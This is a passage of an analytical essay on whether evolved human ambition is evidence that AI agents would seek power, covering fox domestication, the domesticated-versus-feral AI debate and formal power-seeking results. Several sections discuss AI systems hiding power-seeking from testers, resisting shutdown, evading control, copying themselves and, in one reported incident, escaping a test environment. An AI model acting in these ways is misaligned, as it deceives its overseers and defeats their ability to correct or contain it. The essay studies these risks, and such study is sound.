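| To gather tools, energy and savings | Yes, while more is worth the cost | Yes, and sooner, before others take them |
| To be stronger than others | No | Yes, if others could take what it needs |
| To have rank and deference | No | Only if they bring help or resources |
| To see rivals do badly | No | Only if their losses make the goal easier to reach |

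Pinker says an inherently competitive process gave us the goals of "dominating rivals and amassing resources." But a planner could have good reason to amass resources even if it had never had a competitor. It would have reason to dominate rivals only if they existed and stood in its way, though a designed agent could face such rivals as easily as an evolved one. The motives that depend most on our evolutionary history are the wish to outrank people who pose no obstacle and the pleasure of seeing them fail.

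## Does breeding for tameness show that power drives are optional?

If selection favours aggression because winning contests brings offspring, it should favour other traits when reproduction depends on something else. Breeders create this situation whenever they decide which animals may reproduce.

### The Russian fox experiment

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness. He started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms and chose those that showed less fear when someone put a hand into their cage (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019, *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*). Most of the founders were fearful, aggressive or both (*Human Social Evolution*). In each generation only about 5% of the males and 20% of the females in the tame line bred (*Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological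 change in domesticated silver foxes*).

By the sixth generation, about 2% of the pups would lick the hand of Belyaev's colleague Lyudmila Trut, roll over for belly rubs and cry when people walked away. In the next generation, 10% did, according to Undark's *How to Tame a Fox and Build a Dog*. The share of these "elite" foxes eventually reached about 70% (Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*).

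Such strict breeding works very fast. Suppose tameness follows a bell curve and genes account for 30% of its variation. Breeding only the tamest 5% of males and 20% of females would make each generation about half a standard deviation tamer than the last. With the same genetic share, natural selection in the earlier example raised the average desire for status by only about 0.004 standard deviations per generation.

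Belyaev's foxes also came from farm stock that was already unusually friendly. Lord and colleagues traced them to Prince Edward Island in Canada, where fur farmers had bred foxes since the late 19th century. Earlier attempts to breed foxes in captivity had failed, and captive females often ate their young. Belyaev picked especially calm foxes from the descendants of the island's stock. When he tried the same thing with wild river otters, few bred successfully and he gave up.

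Lord and colleagues also doubt the popular claim that selection for tameness alone gave the foxes floppy ears and patchy coats, though *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* calls their criteria too restrictive. As ScienceAlert points out, Lord and colleagues don't dispute that Belyaev bred tamer foxes. Their criticism shows that ten generations may not be enough to tame a wild species, and that a breeder needs some fairly calm animals to start with.

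The experiment is good evidence that docility can succeed when someone else controls reproduction. It is weaker evidence about power drives in general. Belyaev selected foxes for how they reacted to people, not for how they treated one another, so a fox that is tame with people may still bully other foxes.

### Will competition breed selfish AI?

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that selection will probably make AI systems selfish, meaning that they will act in ways that spread their own traits at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. He thinks AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection because AI systems differ, some do better than others, and developers copy the successful ones.

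Hendrycks expects firms and armies that hand more decisions to AI to beat those that don't. He also expects them to adopt the most effective agents, which he thinks will tend to have weak moral constraints. For example, an agent that must never break the law has fewer options than one that only has to avoid getting caught. Agents that gain influence or make themselves hard to switch off will also tend to last longer. A careful developer can't prevent this alone, because less careful ones may take its customers.

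This argument is stronger for ruthlessness towards outsiders than for disobedience. A firm may profit from an agent that deceives its competitors, but it has strong reason to replace one that deceives the firm itself. Competition could therefore favour agents that, like guard dogs, are aggressive towards outsiders but obey their owners. Hendrycks would reply that owners will stop checking once an agent has worked well for long enough. This is plausible, but it depends on how much harm the owners expect a failure to cause.

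### Degrees of natural selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that this makes selfish AI likely. They draw on Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In a typical Darwinian case, offspring inherit their traits from a small number of parents, copying is accurate but not perfect, and variants mostly differ in small ways. Marginal cases lack some of these features. Most computer viruses copy themselves but don't mutate, and empires grow at different rates without clearly having offspring.

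AI development differs from typical natural selection in several ways. Developers borrow ideas from their rivals, so a new system has no clear parents. They can also redesign a system from scratch and partly predict what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that people choose which systems to keep.

The foxes suggest that this last difference is the one that matters. They had two parents each and inherited their traits in the ordinary way, yet they became docile because people chose which of them bred. Borrowing traits between lineages doesn't make evolution any safer. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* notes that bacteria become resistant to antibiotics by copying genes from quite different bacteria, instead of waiting for the right mutation.

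Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI with domesticated animals, using human control of reproduction as the test of domestication. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since most choose their own mates.

| | Who decides what reproduces | What tends to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Wild foxes | Nobody | Whatever leaves the most surviving offspring |
| Belyaev's foxes | The breeders | Tolerance of people |
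| AI under human control | Developers, influenced by customers and regulators | Whatever these people want |
| AI that copies itself freely | Nobody, or the AI itself | Whatever gets copied most, unless the AI plans otherwise |

Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI could be a grave danger if it "went feral", that is, reproduced and competed without human control. Even then, they think an intelligent system might plan its own development instead of leaving it to blind selection.

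They answer the worry about competition with examples from other industries. Flying and nuclear power became safer over decades of commercial rivalry. Serious security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to the bankruptcy of the airline Pan Am. These examples show that competition doesn't always erode safety, but they involve accidents that the public could see and blame on a particular company. Competition would do less to prevent an AI system from causing harm that nobody noticed or could trace to its maker.

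### The 2026 exchange in PNAS

In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control weakens. They warn that ecosystem scenarios reliably produce cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

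*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research) objects to the comparison with domestication mainly because breeders have usually selected animals for traits that don't affect control, such as the taste of milk, while developers select AI for greater intelligence, which could help it escape control.

In *Domesticated, not feral*, a letter to the journal, Boudry replied that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close AI is to dangerous evolution. He makes his case at greater length in the essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, where he points out that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control.

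Neither comparison is close. Belyaev selected foxes for controllability itself, so breeders can do more than Müller and colleagues' contrast suggests. But he selected for only that trait, while AI developers want systems that are both obedient and very capable. A breeder who also chose foxes for skill at opening latches might get friendly foxes that were hard to keep in a cage. Chess programs don't settle the matter either, since skill at chess gives a program no means of escaping control.

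The two sides also disagree about how to classify current methods. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, AI coding agents rewrite their own code, and the more successful versions produce further versions. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, because the agents succeed by doing well on coding tests that people chose.

Müller and colleagues add that anyone can copy and modify an AI model once its developer has published it, so many users with different aims do the selecting. Boudry compares these users to the thousands of people who bred dogs for different traits. This variety makes it less likely that all AI will become power-seeking, but it doesn't rule out one dangerous variant that spreads widely.

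### Can breeders see what they are selecting?

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) makes a stronger point against relying on breeders. People will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a system fails dangerously once in 100,000 uses, testers who try it 10,000 times have only about a 10% chance of seeing it fail. If people then use it a million times a day, it will fail about ten times a day.

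In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that dog breeders also selected for behaviour without knowing anything about genetics. That is true, but a breeder who misses a dangerous trait in one dog puts only a few people at risk.

Deception makes testing harder still. An AI system that understands how its developers choose between systems might hide traits they would reject. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would do this only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain how selfishness arose. They also say that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

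Suppose 80 of 100 AI variants are docile, 15 openly seek power and 5 seek power but hide it. Testing removes the 15, leaving the hidden power-seekers as about 6% of the rest. If they do no better than the docile variants, their share stays the same. But if they do slightly better at the tasks developers reward, and so have 10% more successors in each round, their share will reach about 30% after 20 rounds. Hidden power-seeking therefore builds up gradually only if it improves performance or otherwise makes a variant more likely to be chosen.

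Boudry argues that the deception seen so far is only apparent, because language models imitate the people who wrote the text they learned from. He says once a model is in use, its future spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. But he also says that laboratories respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining models and selecting against it. If so, a deceptive tendency that laboratories miss is more likely to survive into later models than one they notice. This could be true even if the model has no wish to survive.

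### What happens if AI copies itself?

The best-known example of an ecosystem scenario is Tierra, a virtual world that the ecologist Tom Ray created. Its programs copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for memory and processing time. The only selective pressure was for rapid copying (*Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*). Shorter programs spread because they took less time to copy. Parasites then evolved that used other programs to reproduce, followed by parasites of those parasites and forms of immunity (*Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*).

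Tierra shows that selfish behaviour can evolve without anyone designing it. But its programs had no desire for power or anything else, and many succeeded by becoming simpler. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research makes a similar point with the rabies virus, which manipulates its hosts without being intelligent. So uncontrolled selection could produce dangerous AI without producing a power drive.

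Müller and colleagues also warn that imperfect attempts to control such systems will favour the ones that are best at evading control. Suppose there are a million copies of a program, and 1,000 of them are unusually good at hiding. Each week defenders remove 99% of the ordinary copies and 90% of the evasive ones, and each survivor then becomes 20 copies. The total falls to about 16,000 after three weeks, but by then half the copies are evasive and the total starts to rise again. If each survivor became only 9 copies, both kinds would die out. Imperfect control can therefore work if defenders remove even the most evasive copies faster than they multiply.

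Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. This is only modestly reassuring because, unlike parasites, which need living hosts, a self-copying AI would need people only as long as they kept its computers running. Boudry notes that early humans drove several large animal species to extinction, but he thinks AI under human control would help people fight feral AI.

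People disagree about how near this is. The reply by Müller and colleagues cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they hacked into computers to do so. A reader of Boudry's later essay points to an incident in which AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Escaping is different from reproducing, and none of this shows a population of AI systems evolving in the wild. But it does show that people control the copying of AI systems less completely than Belyaev controlled the breeding of his foxes.

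Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking whether each system can copy itself, pass on changes and generate new variants, whether those variants face selection, and whether the system can act on the outside world. This would be more useful than calling a system domesticated or feral, because it could have some of these properties and not others. Boudry and his opponents already agree that nobody should release self-replicating AI agents.

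### What breeding leaves open

Selection produces power drives only under some criteria, which weakens any argument that goes straight from "AI undergoes selection" to "AI will want power". Our ancestors had no breeder, but levelling may have had a similar effect if groups killed or drove out bullies who would otherwise have had more children.

The evidence from domestication doesn't test the instrumental convergence thesis. Boudry and Friederich explicitly set the thesis aside. Boudry elsewhere calls the argument for it "weak and speculative", but domestication doesn't show that it is. An agent without any power drive might still seek power to help it perform a task that people bred it for. The foxes aren't evidence either way, because nobody gave them a task that more power would have helped them complete.

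## Are evolved power drives evidence for instrumental convergence?

Our ancestors probably benefited from power, unlike Belyaev's foxes. Defenders of instrumental convergence can take this benefit as a sign that power helps many kinds of agents. Pinker and LeCun think it explains why people want power and machines won't.

### Human ambition as a "good trick"

In 2014 the philosopher John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, compared convergent goals to what Dennett calls "good tricks", solutions so widely useful that separate lineages keep arriving at them. Eyesight, for example, helps in nearly every environment and has evolved many times. If power is also a good trick, human ambition is one lineage's route to something that other agents would find too.

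Competition for rank appears in animals as distantly related as cichlid fish, meerkats and chimpanzees. But it is much less consistent across species than eyesight, and female orangutans live without it. Gathering energy, storing it and avoiding destruction are far more common, since even oaks do all three. Danaher's comparison therefore fits resource acquisition and self-preservation better than competition for rank.

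Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares answer objections like Pinker's in *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI steering a robot across a street to fetch coffee. The AI avoids the traffic because a smashed robot can't fetch coffee, and it can work this out without fearing death. They call survival instincts "one way of doing the work" of staying alive while pursuing other goals. An agent without those instincts still has to keep itself alive some other way, perhaps by calculation.

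This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a machine without evolved drives would have no reason to protect itself. It is less convincing about wealth, because crossing a street safely takes very little power. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow describes a similar errand, in which an agent's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources or improve its own mind would delay the milk, so the agent has a reason not to do either.

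The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has set out one of the most detailed arguments that AI might seek power, points out that the argument starts from the usefulness of power, not from human behaviour. He thinks this usefulness follows "almost by definition" (quoted in Tarsney 2025, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*). On this view, the argument is only slightly weakened if human ambition turns out to be poor evidence for instrumental convergence.

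### One goal in many environments

Danaher noticed the main weakness in his own comparison. Natural selection involves one overarching goal in many environments, whereas Bostrom's thesis covers many possible final goals as well as many environments.

Suppose we want to know how often power would help across 100 final goals and 100 environments. Natural selection gives us direct evidence about only one of those goals, leaving descendants. If power helped with that goal in 90 of the environments, we would know that it is useful in many environments, but we would have no direct evidence about the other 99 goals. Studying more species adds evidence about more environments, but still only for the same goal.

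Animals pursue food, warmth, safety and mates rather than descendants as such, so one could reply that living things have many different goals. But selection kept these motives because they led to descendants. Finding that power helps with all of them therefore doesn't show that it would help with goals unrelated to reproduction.

A better reply is that some of the other rows may resemble the one we know, since energy and protection help an animal to breed and would also help a robot to prove theorems. This reply depends on whether power brought our ancestors things that help with many goals, like the land won at Ngogo, or mainly brought them mates.

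A feature that neural networks learn across different tasks is better evidence of convergence across goals than another species that competes for rank would be. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) mentions that computer vision networks reliably learn to detect edges, which suggests that detecting edges is useful for a range of tasks. This evidence is limited, because people chose the tasks and all of them involve images.

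### Did selection reward power directly?

Boudry makes a different argument against the thesis in *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, an essay published by Human Progress. He argues that all goal-directed behaviour in organisms traces back to the reproduction of genes. Animals usually have to stay alive to reproduce, so he attributes their persistent drive to survive to selection rather than intelligence.

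Boudry is right that a power drive doesn't need much intelligence, since cichlid fish fight for rank without being especially clever. But this doesn't count against Bostrom's view, because he doesn't think intelligence by itself creates a desire for power.

Boudry adds that no chess program resists when someone switches it off just before checkmate. An ordinary chess program can't consider being switched off, because it represents only the board. Omohundro's robot knows about its plug and can try to stop someone pulling it, so the behaviour of ordinary chess programs is weak evidence of what such a robot would do.

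Boudry's stronger point is that designers can give a machine goals that apply only while it is running and remain subject to further instructions. An agent that really had such a goal would have little reason to resist shutdown. This is consistent with the thesis, which covers a wide range of goals but not all of them. But if designers could reliably produce goals of this kind, the thesis would matter much less in practice. Boudry mostly argues that they should do this and does less to show that they can.

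One of Boudry's exceptions supports the case for instrumental convergence. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, and selection favoured this because her death protects a colony full of relatives. Even in animals, selection favours sacrificing survival when that serves reproduction better, as we would expect if survival were a means to reproduction. Boudry also says that genes have "interests" because their own future numbers are at stake, although they intend nothing. A planner could have a reason to avoid shutdown without a stake of that kind, as long as it had a goal that shutdown would prevent it from reaching.

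### How far should the human case change our minds?

Numbers make the inference easier to judge. We can give the instrumental convergence thesis a starting chance of 50%, and give the other 50% to a rival hypothesis that power helps only creatures that compete to reproduce. We then multiply each chance by how likely humans would be to have power drives if that hypothesis were true, and rescale the results to add up to 100%.

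Our ancestors competed to reproduce, so the rival hypothesis also predicts human power drives. If each hypothesis starts with a 50% chance of being true and makes those drives 90% likely, both products are 45%, and the human case leaves both chances at 50%. The table shows the results for other figures.

| Likelihood of human power drives under the thesis | Likelihood under the rival | Chance that the thesis is true, starting from 50% |
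|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 90% | 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 30% | 75% |
| 60% | 90% | 40% |

Both 90% figures may be too high, because the link between status and children is weak and people might pursue status by ordinary reasoning. But only their ratio matters, so lowering both to 45% would make no difference. The evidence would substantially support the thesis only if we had a reason to think that competition for offspring alone would seldom produce a taste for power. The Hawk–Dove game and the paternity records of chimpanzees and bonobos suggest that it often could.

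The human case could even count slightly against the thesis. Bostrom makes an exception for agents with equally strong competitors, which our ancestors had. Under the rival explanation, power is useful to such creatures in particular, so it may give more reason to expect their power drives than the thesis does.

Human ambition does count against a third hypothesis, that power helps almost nobody. Suppose we start with a 40% chance for the thesis, 40% for the rival and 20% for the third, under which human power drives are only 10% likely. After we take these drives into account, the thesis and the rival each rise to about 49%, and the third falls to about 3%. In this example, the human case raises the probability of the thesis without favouring it over the rival.

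The length of evolutionary history strengthens the evidence only if power-seeking is more likely under the thesis than under the rival hypothesis. If each of ten independent lineages were 1.2 times as likely to seek power under the thesis, together they would raise its probability from 50% to 86%. If both hypotheses predicted each lineage equally well, the probability would stay at 50% however many lineages there were. The historian Yuval Noah Harari appealed to this long history when he told the World Economic Forum that four billion years of evolution had shown that "anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) suggests that this is a skewed view of evolution.

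### Looking at agents with other goals

To tell the hypotheses apart, we need agents whose aims have little to do with reproduction, such as certain organisations. Orders of celibate monks, bird charities and chess federations raise money, keep reserves and defend their legal rights. If this behaviour is 90% likely under the thesis and 50% likely under the rival, observing it raises the probability of the thesis from 50% to 64%.

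But monks and chess officials share the same evolved psychology. A treasurer may build up a chess federation's reserves because he enjoys feeling important. If such motives make the same behaviour 85% likely under the rival hypothesis, observing it raises the probability of the instrumental convergence thesis only to 51%.

But a shared psychology casts doubt only on why people seek money, not on whether money helps them. A bird charity with twice the budget can usually protect more marshland, whatever drives its staff inherited. A recluse who secretly saves for a telescope can buy one even though the savings bring him no status. Such cases are common enough to rule out the strict form of the rival explanation without any evolutionary theory.

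A weaker alternative explanation is still possible. Power may help mainly with the sorts of things people want, in a world where other people accept money and can offer help. Human goals vary a great deal, but they may still be a small and fairly similar subset of all the goals an agent could have.

Artificial agents can have goals unrelated to reproduction. OpenAI researchers trained two teams of AI agents to play hide and seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams still learned to take control of the blocks and ramps, and the hiders learned to lock ramps away where the seekers couldn't use them. The experiment is good evidence that control can be useful to agents that don't reproduce. It is weaker evidence that control is useful for most goals, because these agents had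 opponents and the objects could decide who won.

### What formal work adds

Mathematical arguments for the thesis don't use the human case. In a paper finalised in 2021, Turner and colleagues proved the first general results about the statistical tendencies of optimal behaviour. They considered an agent that moves between a limited number of states, receives a reward in each and always acts optimally. They shuffled the rewards among the states in every possible order and counted how often each action was best.

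Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or choose one of nine other states to stay in forever. If we assign ten different rewards to these ten outcomes at random, shutdown gets the largest reward in 10% of the arrangements, so an agent that cares about its long-run reward will avoid shutdown in the other 90%. Turner and colleagues concluded that the tendency to seek power comes from the structure of the environment and "not from anthropomorphism". They conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

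Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) shows how much this depends on how we count endings. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with a "Dreamland" that the agent can never leave, made up of harmless states such as counting sheep. With 91 states in Dreamland and nine elsewhere, the same shuffling sends the agent to Dreamland 91% of the time. A defender could reply that a sensible agent would see the 91 states as much alike and wouldn't be drawn to them, but then the number of endings is also a poor guide to whether the agent would accept shutdown.

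Thorstad also objects that shuffling an agent's values tells us little about the values it has. A man who helps an old lady across the road could instead have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her. Most ways of shuffling his values over these four acts would put a crime first, but that doesn't make him likely to commit one. This objection's strength depends on how reliably training gives AI systems the values their designers want. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers try to choose good rewards, but thought it might still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

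Gallow asks what an agent would probably do if we knew nothing about its desires, and finds that it would be somewhat biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping its current desires and making choices that lead to more choices later. For example, if an agent sees five prizes one at a time, can take only one, and is equally likely to prefer any of them, it will pass up the first 80% of the time.

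None of these is a bias towards survival or resources as such. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can end a game safely or play Russian roulette, and it gets the same choice again each time it survives. Most possible plans begin with playing, so an agent with random desires that sticks to its plans will probably play. Gallow also lets the agent care about anything, including how it reaches an outcome, so it might dislike hoarding. Assuming so little about an agent's desires makes its behaviour harder to predict, which partly explains why few items on Bostrom's list hold up in his analysis.

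Tarsney defends more of the thesis. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one position offers every option that another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose it. If it extends the agent's options in every direction, almost any agent will choose it. Survival is usually a position of the first kind, because an agent that stays alive can do nothing and get roughly the outcome it would have got by dying.

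Most real choices open some options and close others, so there may be no answer to which of two positions gives an agent more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 50% and leave the others at about 17% each. The table gives the agent's chance of getting an outcome it likes in each position.

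| | Can rule out one outcome | Can make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that likes three of the four outcomes | 100% | 83% |
| Agent that likes only one | 33% | 50% |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants help reaching the best. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict both agents' choices without knowing more about their goals.

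He thinks the thesis is more informative about an agent with a good chance of nearly absolute power, because almost any agent would want to be able to bring about almost any outcome. It is less informative in a world like ours, where even the strongest people can't hope for anything close to that and seeking power may mean giving up a quiet private life. Humans evolved in such a world, so their evolution tests the thesis under the conditions where it is least informative.

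Power in Tarsney's sense also differs from rank. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so meek that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested. Each has complete power over the order, but nobody is dominant. His results therefore give an agent a reason to want to be above others only when they stand in its way.

### From usefulness to behaviour

Agents may not pursue power even when it would help them, as with the scientist who stays in her laboratory. Gallow would find it helpful to be a billionaire, but he is unlikely to try because he values the time it would take more than the money. Carlsmith accepts that starting a billion-dollar company makes little sense for most people, but adds that most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars.

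Thorstad distinguishes three claims that arguments about AI often conflate: that power helps agents reach their goals, that they pursue it, and that they pursue it so far that they would permanently disempower humanity. He argues that leading defences of instrumental convergence don't establish the third claim, which the argument for catastrophe needs, but he doesn't show that it is false. Human evolution is some evidence that power can be useful and that one species came to pursue it. It is very weak evidence for the third claim, since few people want to rule the world and most have values that would stop them from doing whatever it took.

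Turner has since stressed on his website, TurnTrout, that facts about the world determine which plans would work and what each would sacrifice, but that predicting which plan an agent will choose also requires an assumption about how it makes decisions. He imagines standing in a hallway with apples behind a one-way door at one end and bananas behind a one-way door at the other. The building prevents him from having both, but it doesn't determine which he will choose. Similarly, an agent that hates lying may accept a lower chance of success to stay honest.

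Natural selection favours whatever traits leave more descendants than rival traits do, with no moral constraint on how they do it. Human power drives may therefore be some evidence about a system that people train hard on a single measure of success, if nothing in its training penalises harmful ways of succeeding. They are much weaker evidence about an agent that cares about several things at once.

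### Does the evolutionary origin refute the thesis, support it or neither?

Evidence that natural selection produced human ambition doesn't refute the instrumental convergence thesis. To refute it, objectors would have to show that agents seek power only when selection has given them a drive to do so, or that power is of little use to agents that don't compete for descendants. An explanation of why humans seek power shows neither, since other agents could seek it for other reasons.

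To support the thesis, defenders must show more than that power helped our ancestors reproduce. They must show that it did so by bringing things that are useful for many other goals, and that humans would be less likely to have power drives if power were useful only in reproductive competition. The evidence for the first claim is mixed. The evidence for the second is poor, because the view that power is useful only in reproductive competition also predicts power drives in creatures like our ancestors.

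The human case is neutral evidence if both hypotheses predict it about equally well. That seems nearly true of the desires for rank and dominance. The evolutionary record may slightly support the idea that resources and survival are convergent goals, since almost all living things need energy and protection. But we can already see that money helps bird charities and people who want telescopes, and those cases cover a wider range of goals than natural selection does.
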